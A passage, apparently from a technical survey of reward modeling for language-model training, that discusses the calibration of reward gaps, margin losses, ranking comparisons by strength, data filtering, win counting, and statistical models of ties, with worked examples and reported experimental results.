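| Mathematics, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

However, flatness is an ambiguous sign, because the policy gradient also vanishes when all the policy's likely answers get the same reward, whether they are all good or all exploit the same flaw. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor flat regions where the reward is wrong, although they did not see this happen. Combining their method with a sigmoid could make a small gradient even harder to interpret, because the sigmoid flattens the reward wherever scores are high, including where the reward model is mistaken.

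## Calibration and strength of preference

Capping, widening and normalizing all change reward gaps without checking them against anything outside the reward model. Calibration checks the gaps by comparing the probabilities they imply with how often the higher-scoring answer is the one people prefer or the one that matches an answer key.

### From a gap to a probability

A reward gap of 1.39 implies a preference probability of $\sigma(1.39)\approx0.80$. If the reward model is calibrated, the higher-scoring answer wins 80% of the pairs with that gap.

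Suppose a test contains $n$ pairs. Let $q_i$ be the predicted probability that the first-listed answer wins pair $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The three usual measures are

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar z_b-\bar q_b\big|,\qquad \mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i(q_i-z_i)^2,$$

$$\text{log loss}=-\frac1n\sum_i\big[z_i\ln q_i+(1-z_i)\ln(1-q_i)\big].$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width. For each bin $b$ of $n_b$ pairs, it compares the average prediction $\bar q_b$ with the observed frequency $\bar z_b$. The Brier score is the average squared error of the individual predictions. Log loss is the Bradley-Terry training loss, computed on new pairs.

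Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly and always scores one answer 4.6 higher than the other. That gap implies a 99% probability, for every pair, that the higher-scored answer is better. The table compares this model with the same model with all its rewards divided by 4.2, and with a model that gives every answer the same score.

| | Gap of 4.6 | Divided by 4.2 | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
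| Predicted probability | 99% | 75% | 50% |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75% | 75% | none |
| ECE | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.245 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| Log loss | 1.16 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The overconfident model has a higher log loss than a model that assigns 50% probability to each response in every pair, because each pair it ranks wrongly has a loss of 4.6. Dividing all the rewards by a suitable constant greater than 1 corrects the overconfidence without changing any ranking.

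The last column shows a weakness of ECE. If the answers appear in random order, the first one wins half the time, so a model that always predicts 50% has no calibration error. The Brier score and log loss don't have this problem. If the first answer wins with probability $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The second term penalizes miscalibration. The first term is small only when the predictions separate near-certain pairs from doubtful ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore reports ECE but uses the other two measures to decide which reward is better.

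For temperature correction, developers choose the divisor that gives the lowest log loss on labeled pairs. In the example, this divisor is $4.6/\ln 3\approx4.2$. A related method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and predicts $\sigma(as+b)$ from a score $s$. When $s$ is the reward of the first answer minus that of the second, $b$ should be zero, because swapping the answers must change a prediction of $q$ to $1-q$.

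Neither correction can fix the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose a reward model gives a gap of 2 to pairs on which 60% of people agree and also to pairs on which 95% agree. Dividing both gaps by the same number leaves them equal, so no divisor can make both predictions correct.

### Measurements on reward models

*Calibrated Preference Learning* reports the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. It leaves out the Ties category and uses the Plackett-Luce model to turn the rewards of each prompt's one correct and three wrong answers into each answer's probability of being the best. It then pools these probabilities over all prompts and computes the expected calibration error (ECE).

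Reward models with lower calibration error tended to be more accurate, but ranking the models by calibration did not give exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The link was strongest for the Focus and Safety categories and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. The researchers suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two because a small mistake makes an answer entirely wrong.

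Part of the link between calibration and accuracy comes from the benchmark's design. The correct answer is the same for everyone, so a reward model that always ranks it first is perfectly calibrated only if its reward gaps are infinite. The benchmark therefore measures a model's confidence that an answer is correct, not the share of people who would prefer it. ECE also depends on the reward scale. Dividing all of a model's rewards by a million would give every answer a probability of about 25%. Since a quarter of the answers are correct, ECE would fall almost to zero with no change in accuracy. Comparing the models' Brier scores after temperature correction would remove the effect of the arbitrary scale and penalize uninformative probabilities, which ECE does not.

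The paper also proves that a model can be calibrated on pairs without being calibrated on the favorite among several answers, and vice versa. A good result on groups of four therefore doesn't show that the model is calibrated on pairs.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained reward models on users' reactions instead of labeled pairs. A language model read the messages that users sent after an answer and sorted them into levels of satisfaction. This gave 186,000 examples with a level $y$ from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model learns the probability $P_k$ that the level exceeds $k$, with the loss

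$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbf 1[y>k]\log P_k+\mathbf 1[y\le k]\log(1-P_k)\Big].$$

Its reward is $1+P_1+P_2+P_3$, the expected level. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, this has a fixed zero point and unit. But the sum treats all steps between levels as equally large, which the users' messages don't establish.

Peng and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on half of a test set of answer pairs and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM. Because the fit adjusts the scale, the low ECE doesn't mean that the raw gaps were already good probabilities. A more informative result is that accuracy rose to 87% when they kept only the pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half of the total, so larger gaps went with more reliable choices.

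Individual rewards can be badly calibrated even when the gaps between them are informative. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the logistic function to single rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, a model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The resulting probabilities implied that 90% of a set of answers were correct, but only 47% were. The reward scale's arbitrary zero point alone can explain such an error. On RM-Bench pairs, after calibration with 100 labels, the same model had a Brier score of 0.079, half that of Agnihotri and Kapoor's own judge.

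### Calibrated judges in reinforcement learning

Agnihotri and Kapoor then used calibrated probabilities as rewards to train a policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. The reward for an answer was a judge's probability that its final result was correct. The judge, which had no reference answer, was a language model with about 27 billion parameters that FuturixAI, the researchers' company, had trained further to answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities. For comparison, the researchers used the same base model without this training and read the probability it gave to each option letter.

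Both judges got the same Platt scaling, fitted once on 1,024 labeled answers from four other language models. The policy was trained using GRPO without division by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the rewards affected the updates. The table gives each judge's calibration on the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, and the policy's accuracy on MATH-500.

| Reward | ECE | Brier score | Policy accuracy |
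|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Untrained judge | 0.141 | 0.106 | 75.5% |
| Trained judge | 0.074 | 0.077 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The trained judge's calibration error was about half the untrained judge's, but the policy it trained scored only 1.3 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 3.1). Each reward had a single training run. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains the better policy.

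The paper attributes the small difference to the makeup of the groups of eight answers that GRPO compares. In 57% of the groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so neither judge could provide much useful signal. The trained judge's advantage came from the remaining groups. When only one of the eight answers was correct, it gave that answer the highest reward 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the untrained judge.

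This explanation concerns ranking, which also differed between the judges, so even a clear difference between the policies would not have shown that calibration caused it. A cleaner experiment would compare the trained judge with and without its Platt scaling, which changes the gaps between scores but preserves their ranking. With the published coefficients, raw probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.06, 0.36 and 0.85. The two gaps are equal before scaling, but afterwards the upper one is 1.6 times the lower.

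Calibration is also a poor measure of the reward gaps within a group of answers to the same problem. Suppose a policy solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and a judge gives every answer to the first problem 0.9 and every answer to the second 0.1. This judge has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.09, but the policy learns nothing because the rewards within each group are equal. A useful evaluation also has to measure calibration or ranking within prompts, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did for ranking.

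A calibration fitted on one set of answers may fail on another. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the trained judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, while 17% were correct. With partial credit for the steps before the first error, correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with 1 under the answer key. The policy finished 1.2 points behind one trained on the answer key, again within the noise.

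The partial credit narrows the gap by design, and the narrow gap is a likelier cause of the shortfall than overconfidence, which Agnihotri and Kapoor blame. If a judge overrates all the answers to a prompt equally, subtracting the group's average removes the error.

There is little other evidence on reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues used online DPO, which repeatedly trains on pairs of the policy's own new answers. This raised the policy's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using ArmoRM. But each pair was the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers, so the training used only the ranking. *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) describes two variants of PPO by Leng and colleagues that lowered calibration error while maintaining accuracy, but did not improve the quality of the answers.

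*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) uses "calibration" for a linear correction in the reward computation. In each of two environments, training with eight settings of the correction gave nearly the same results. This suggests that small errors in the correction's two coefficients do little harm, but it doesn't test whether rewards need to match probabilities. Zhang and colleagues expect their method DDO-RM, which turns reward values directly into target probabilities, to be more sensitive to miscalibration than methods that use only order, but they leave testing this to future work. None of these experiments shows that better calibration, with the ranking held fixed, produces a better policy.

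### Adding a margin to the loss

Developers have also tried to teach reward models the size of gaps directly. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta's labelers graded how much better the chosen answer was, and the researchers subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap in the loss:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m\big).$$

Meta added a margin to the ranking loss for Llama 2's reward models, which trained them to leave a larger gap between the scores of two responses when annotators had a clearer preference. Compared with the same loss without a margin, this improved accuracy slightly, mainly on pairs with a clear preference. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the amount of training data grew.

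The margin keeps the training signal strong for longer. At a reward gap of 3, the gradient weight is 0.05 without a margin and 0.5 with a margin of 3. Gaps can still grow beyond the margin. The developer also has to decide how many points of margin to assign to "slightly better".

Adding a margin to the training loss also makes the reward gaps harder to read as probabilities. Suppose 75% of labelers prefer one answer and every label has a margin of 1, whichever answer the labeler chose. The best-fitting gap rises from 1.10 to 1.78, which the logistic function converts to 86% instead of 75%.

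### Ranking comparisons by strength

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes only that some signal shows which of two preferences is stronger, and it does not assign a number to each grade. The signal might be how quickly a labeler chose, how strong the labeler said the preference was, or how many labelers agreed. Some people always answer faster than others, so the method can compare response times only when they come from the same labeler.

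The method sorts a group of comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce this order with its gaps. If $d_1,\dots,d_k$ are the gaps in that order, each taken as chosen minus rejected, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{d_j}}{1+\sum_{l=j}^{k}e^{d_l}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero that is always ranked last, which pushes every other gap to be positive. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

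Suppose a group has two comparisons, one with a strong preference and one with a weak preference. If the reward gap is 2 for the strong preference and 1 for the weak one, the loss is 0.72. Swapping the gaps raises it to 1.53, but the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per pair, training each version 30 times. Ranking by agreement raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry, and matched the Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by stated strength ("slight" or "clear") added 0.6 points, which is within the noise. Response times did not help, perhaps because the labelers also had to fill in other fields.

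The Bradley-Terry baseline used no information about agreement, so the result shows that agreement is useful, but not that ranking comparisons is the best way to use it. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the share of votes would be a natural baseline to test against.

RewardBench 2 accuracy also doesn't measure whether the gaps improved. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring this with the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between the absolute gaps in true quality and the absolute gaps in reward over random pairs of answers. It ignores the unit, the zero point and the direction of each gap. Computing it requires true quality values, which exist in simulations but not for ordinary text. In simulations, ResponseRank scored higher on it than Bradley-Terry. In small experiments with simulated robots and driving, ResponseRank's rewards generally led to better policies,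 though the improvement was often smaller than the uncertainty. Training a language model at scale with such rewards remains untested.

### Keeping only pairs with large gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, change the data instead of the loss. They train a reward model on all the pairs and compute the absolute gap between the two rewards in each pair. They then use the ordinary loss to train a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps.

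The test used PPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged how often the policy's answer beat the dataset's preferred one. The table shows the best result for each kind of filtering and, in brackets, the share of the data kept.

| Policy | All data | Random subset | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
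| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Choosing the best of several subset sizes gives both filtered columns an advantage over the first. The random subsets had the same advantage, but filtering by gap still beat them by 6 to 9 points.

The researchers justify the filter using the difference between the loss on a single label and the expected loss over many labelers. For one pair with gap $d$ and agreement $p$, this difference is $(1-p)\,|d|$. Their derivation treats the two factors as independent, but they also estimate $p$ as $\sigma(d)$. With that estimate, the difference is zero at a gap of 0, peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and then declines. So the theory doesn't explain why removing the pairs with the smallest gaps should help.

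A simpler explanation is that many of those labels are close to random. GPT-4 judged 512 training pairs twelve times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, it made the same choice all twelve times on more than half, and its choices matched the dataset's labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it made the same choice all twelve times on fewer than 40%.

Lin and colleagues also report higher "calibrated accuracy" after filtering. They define this as the average of $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. Actual accuracy stayed about the same, so the increase shows that the reward model became more confident, which could make its calibration better or worse.

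*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends the opposite selection for DPO. It keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps in the implicit rewards of a DPO-trained policy, because the policy has yet to learn them. Lin and colleagues also tested DPO, but got the best results from the pairs with the largest gaps, with a win rate of 73.6% compared with 66.8% for all the data. The size of the gap alone doesn't show which pairs to keep, since a small gap can mean either a noisy label or a valid label on a difficult pair.

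### Counting wins

Some newer reward models write out a comparison of two answers and then name the better one. Developers usually use the probability that the model assigns to its verdict as the reward for reinforcement learning. *RRC* points out that this probability tends to be near 1 after written reasoning, so it is a poor indicator of how close the comparison was.

*RRC* uses only the verdicts. An answer's reward is 0.1 times the number of other answers it beats. It is compared with either the policy's other answers to the prompt or a fixed set of "anchor" answers from a reference policy. If the verdicts contradict each other (for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the method can search for the order that agrees with the most verdicts.

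The table shows scores on two chat benchmarks for policies that reason before answering. Each policy is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained using GRPO with eight answers per prompt and eight anchors. The reward models all have 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same preference data.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 |
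| Wins against the policy's other answers | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 |
| Wins against anchors, majority of eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 |

Counting wins worked better, but it also used more comparisons. The probability method compares each answer with one reference, which takes eight comparisons per prompt. Counting wins against eight anchors takes 64, and majority voting multiplies that by eight. Averaging the verdict probabilities over the same eight anchors would show how much of the gain comes from counting wins.

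Counting wins against the policy's own answers probably does not make reward gaps proportional to gaps in quality, although the paper requires this proportionality and argues that win counts achieve it. If eight answers have a consistent order, their win counts are 0 to 7, whether the answers differ slightly or enormously. GRPO then turns these counts into the same advantages on every prompt (±0.22, ±0.65, ±1.09 and ±1.53), apart from the effect of a separate formatting reward. The method uses only the ranking, so its success is evidence that a more accurate ranking can be more useful than the gaps a reward model supplies.

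Wins against anchors produce reward gaps of different sizes. They estimate an answer's percentile among the reference policy's answers, much as Balashankar and colleagues did with 100 samples. But an answer slightly better than all eight anchors gets the same reward as one that is far better.

### Agreement is not strength

ResponseRank improved most from using agreement between labelers, but agreement can differ sharply from how much people benefit from the better answer. Suppose each person benefits by a definite amount from getting answer A instead of B, and this amount is negative for those who prefer B.

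| Individual gains from A | Share preferring A | Average gain | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for everyone | 100% | 0.1 | infinite |
| 4 for 75%, −4 for 25% | 75% | 2 | 1.10 |
| 10 for half, −1 for half | 50% | 4.5 | 0 |

The order by agreement is the reverse of the order by average gain. Perfect calibration would not fix this, because a perfectly calibrated reward model would reproduce the last column.

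Agreement tracks strength of preference only if people's judgments vary by a similar amount on every pair of answers, because a larger average gain then outweighs the variation more often. The earlier example of a spelling mistake breaks this condition, since people have little to disagree about when two answers are nearly identical. A question on which experts and beginners need different answers also breaks it. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore treat agreement as a noisy proxy for strength.

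Learning how much better an answer is requires a different kind of observation. Labelers could compare differences, judging whether A improves on B by more than C improves on D. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough rankings of this kind determine quality up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. The comparisons would have to span different prompts, because otherwise each prompt would have its own unit. Labelers could also choose between lotteries over answers. Ratings are easier to collect, but the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4, and one labeler's 3 may mean the same as another's 4.

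These methods show how strong each person's preference for an answer is relative to their other preferences. Averaging across people, as in the table, also requires a common unit. Outcomes sometimes provide one, such as the minutes an answer saves or the cost of the errors it causes.

Testing whether reward gaps are proportional to differences in quality is easier for tasks with checkable answers. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a calibrated probability of correctness equals the average quality of the answers that receive it, so a step from 0.4 to 0.6 is worth as much as one from 0.7 to 0.9. For advice or an essay, someone first has to define the unit of quality.

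## Ties and near-ties

Many prompts have several equally good answers, or answers so close in quality that people can't reliably say which is better. If a user asks for a color of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are both correct, and a reward model should score them about the same, but ranking accuracy doesn't measure whether it does.

### What a ranking test does with equal answers

When labelers have to pick a winner between two equally good responses, the label is random, and any reward model matches it half the time on average. If a fifth of the test pairs are ties like this, even a perfect reward model scores only 90%. Two reward models that get 80% and 90% of the other pairs right score 74% and 82%, so the ties also shrink the gap between them from 10 points to 8.

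Recording such pairs as ties doesn't solve the problem, because sign-based accuracy then counts only exactly equal scores as correct. A gap of 0.001 is an error, just as a gap of 10 is. If one answer really is better, either gap in its favor counts as fully correct, and equal scores count as an error.

In reinforcement learning, an arbitrary reward gap between equally good answers trains the policy to drop one of them. If two answers start out equally likely, a gap of 0.3 with $\beta=0.1$ makes one about 20 times as likely as the other at the KL-regularized optimum. Without a KL penalty, the policy keeps moving towards the higher-scoring answer, and group normalization can magnify even a tiny gap. The average ground-truth reward doesn't reveal this change because the answers are equally good. But users get less variety, and the policy moves away from its starting point without improving its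 answers.

### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built one of RewardBench 2's six domains to measure this. The Ties subset has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each with several correct and several incorrect answers. The researchers wrote the prompts with some help from AI models.

The score is a weighted combination of two tests. Let $C$ be the set of correct answers to a prompt and $W$ the set of wrong ones. The accuracy test requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one:

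$$\min_{y\in C} r(x,y)-\max_{y\in W} r(x,y)>0.$$

The margin test asks whether the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. Measuring the gap from the lowest-scoring correct answer to the highest-scoring wrong one gives

$$\min_{y\in C} r(x,y)-\max_{y\in W} r(x,y)>\max_{y\in C} r(x,y)-\min_{y\in C} r(x,y).$$

The table shows the results of both tests for two invented reward models, along with the KL-regularized optimum for a policy that starts out giving each of the four answers equally often. Setting $\beta$ to 0.55 for Model 1 and 1 for Model 2 makes the wrong answer, brown, equally rare for both models.

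| Answer | Model 1: reward | Model 1: final probability | Model 2: reward | Model 2: final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | 57.5% | 5.0 | 78.2% |
| Green | 2.6 | 27.8% | 3.4 | 15.8% |
| Violet | 2.2 | 13.4% | 2.2 | 4.8% |
| Brown | 0.9 | 1.3% | 0.9 | 1.3% |

Both models pass the accuracy test, with the same 1.3 gap between violet and brown. The spread among the correct colors is 0.8 for Model 1 and 2.8 for Model 2, so only Model 1 passes the margin test. Training on Model 2 removes the wrong answer just as well, but also removes most of the violets. Malik and colleagues justify the margin test by arguing that the push towards correct answers should be stronger than the push towards less variety among them.

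Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the result of either test, so the subset measures the relative size of gaps regardless of the reward scale. The margin test gets harder as the number of correct answers grows. If the scores of equally good answers are drawn at random from the same normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 1.1 standard deviations for two answers and 2.7 for seven.

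A reward model can be excellent at picking the one good answer and still do poorly on Ties. The table compares Ties scores with accuracy on Focus, where the reward model has to find the only on-topic answer among four.

| Reward model | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 96.6 | 67.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 97.0 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5 | 88.3 |
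| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 80.5 | 81.1 |

The two columns use different scoring rules, so a drop from 96.6 to 67.4 means little by itself. The change in the models' order is more informative. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 scores 10 points below the small Skywork model on Focus but 21 points above it on Ties. But with only 102 prompts, differences of a few points could be due to chance. If each prompt were scored as pass or fail, a score of 75% would have a standard error of about 4 points.

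Training data can also make a large difference. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two preference datasets. Their best models scored 62.4 on Ties with one dataset, 56.0 with the other, and 87.6 with both combined. With the combined data, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct also improved with size, from 76.4 at 8 billion parameters to 88.3 at 70 billion.

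*Auto-Rubric* (2025), a paper on giving judges explicit written criteria, reports an even larger jump in the Ties score, from 56.86% to 82.35% for a Qwen3-32B judge. This was the largest gain in any domain. Those percentages correspond to 58 and 84 prompts out of 102, which suggests that the paper counted prompts passed, so they may not be comparable with the weighted scores in the table.

Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on mathematics, coding, knowledge and chat tasks. Ties and Focus scores correlated less with the results than scores in the other domains generally did. The researchers attribute this to both domains testing skills that none of these tasks directly captures, though they still consider the skills valuable. Ties scores also correlate less because best-of-n ignores the size of the gaps between rewards, and choosing red over green doesn't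 affect the result if both count as correct. A fairer test of the margin condition would train policies by reinforcement learning and measure the variety of their correct answers.

### Preference models with a third outcome

The Bradley-Terry model gives no probability to a tie. Statisticians extended it to allow ties decades ago, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two best-known versions.

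Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a judge can't perceive differences below some threshold $\alpha$ and declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller. With reward gap $d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ and $\theta=e^{\alpha}$, the probabilities are

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(y_2\succ y_1)=\sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

$$P(\text{tie})=(\theta^2-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha).$$

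*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that this model is an ordered logit with symmetric cutoffs. The model therefore has the same structure as the reward models that Afsharrad and colleagues trained on graded labels, with "tie" as the middle grade.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different requirement: the odds of winning against losing should still be $e^d$, as in Bradley-Terry. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which gives

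$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}.$$

The parameters $\theta$ and $\nu$ control how common ties are, and the two models reduce to Bradley-Terry when $\theta=1$ and $\nu=0$, respectively. Chen and colleagues chose $\theta=3$ and $\nu=1$, so that two equally good answers tie half the time.

| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
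|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 4 | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

The probability of a tie falls more slowly under Davidson's model as the reward gap grows, so the same share of ties implies a larger gap. The choice of tie model therefore affects the relative size of the learned gaps, as does the choice between Bradley-Terry and Thurstone. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends Davidson's model to choices among more than two items.

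Tie labels can also stop gaps from growing without limit, which win labels allow, because the loss on a tied pair grows with the size of its gap. If $\theta$ or $\nu$ is fixed and the network gives some tied pairs a nonzero gap, the loss has its minimum at a finite scale.

### What forced choices do to the gaps

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens if people follow the Rao-Kupper model but have to name a winner, and so choose at random whenever they see a tie. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to enough of these labels learns the gap

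$$\hat d=d+\ln\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}.$$

The added term always moves the gap towards zero, by at most $\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$. The table shows its effect for $\theta=5$, at which equally good answers tie two thirds of the time.

| True gap | Learned gap | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 58% |
| 3 | 2.15 | 72% |
| 5 | 4.06 | 81% |

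Small gaps shrink by a larger proportion than big ones, so adjusting $\beta$ can't undo the distortion. But the shrinkage is a distortion only if the Rao-Kupper model correctly describes how people judge. The fitted Bradley-Terry gaps still predict the forced choices perfectly, so we can't tell from those choices alone which model describes the labelers better.

Leaderboards often use a simpler method. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), earlier work on ranking chatbots counted a tie as half a win for each side. The equivalent in a reward model's training loss is a target probability of 0.5. On average, this has the same effect as picking the winner by coin flip, including the shrinkage in the table, but without the random noise.

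*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) argues that reward modeling doesn't need the Rao-Kupper model because its tie parameter needs tuning, it handles only three levels of feedback when many developers collect more, and a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people will declare a tie. The last point is fair, since policy training doesn't use that probability. For training, modeling ties matters only if it gives better reward gaps or better policies.

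### Experiments with tie labels

Developers commonly discard near-ties. Chen and colleagues note that the Llama 3 team dropped pairs of similar answers before DPO training, and that the Qwen2 team paired only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. To test the effect of including such pairs, Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence with a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with an automatic metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair.

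Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation labeled as the winner, lowered translation quality at nearly every KL divergence. Summarization showed a similar pattern. When Chen and colleagues replaced Bradley-Terry with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model and labeled the same pairs as ties, performance no longer fell. Adding the tied pairs also kept the policy closer to its starting point, both with Bradley-Terry and with its replacements.

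The gradients explain the difference. In DPO, the gap $d$ is $\beta$ times the amount by which training has shifted the log odds between the two answers. When $d$ is already 2, a win label still pushes it up with weight 0.12, while a tie label pushes it back towards zero, with weight 0.67 under Rao-Kupper and 0.23 under Davidson. Tie labels therefore push the policy to keep both answers in their original proportion, whereas the arbitrary gaps from an ordinary reward model push it away from that proportion.

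Liu and colleagues report gains too, but their evidence is weaker. They had no human tie labels, so they used two language models to identify pairs in HH-RLHF whose responses were equally good. One marked 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and the other marked 3,553. Because so few ties would hardly affect training, they raised the share of ties by leaving out other pairs. The advantage of tie-aware DPO over ordinary DPO grew with that share and was clearest when the training set contained only ties.

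They also tried to correct the gaps learned from data without tie labels. With $\theta=5$, the correction raised a 160-million-parameter model's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4%, and a larger model trained with it beat ordinary DPO in 54% to 56% of the comparisons that weren't ties. However, the algorithm as printed enlarges each gap before passing it to the loss, so with many labels per pair, training would stop at a smaller gap. A true gap of 1 would shrink to 0.33, compared with 0.58 in ordinary training. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the learned gaps moved closer to the true ones.

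Reward models for generated video have adopted the Rao-Kupper loss. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) found that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave many tied pairs large score gaps, while a model trained with the Rao-Kupper loss at $\theta=5$ kept those gaps near zero and still separated clear winners from losers. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same loss, also with $\theta=5$.

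*SoliReward* (2025), also about video, found a case where tie labels made results worse. Its labelers judged each video separately, for example on whether a body looked deformed, and the researchers formed pairs afterwards. When they added 150,000 pairs of bad videos as ties and trained with the Rao-Kupper loss, accuracy was lower and people in the generated videos looked less realistic than with a loss that used only ties between good videos. Two videos can get the same failing label even when one is far worse than the other.

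### Judges with coarse scales

Language model judges often create ties in the same way. Malik and colleagues had judges rate each answer from 1 to 10 and found that they tended to give several answers to a prompt the same rating. A judge that gives 9 to both a flawless solution and one with a small mistake may have detected the mistake, but the scale has no suitable grade for it. In reinforcement learning, equal ratings do not train the policy to favor either answer, which is right for a real tie but loses information when one answer is better.

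Researchers score such ties differently. Malik and colleagues give a judge 0.5 points if the correct answer shares the top rating with one other answer, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie. These are the average scores the judge would get by breaking ties at random. About 2% of the scores are such fractions in the item-level RewardBench 2 results listed in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also uses RewardBench 2, without the Ties subset, but counts every tie for first place as an error. It also tests averaging a judge's ratings over several calls, which can break ties because the averages need not be whole numbers.

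Judges that compare two answers directly can also produce ties. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), the judge compares each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the system records a tie if the verdicts disagree. Such a tie may mean the answers are equally good, or only that the judge favors whichever answer comes first.

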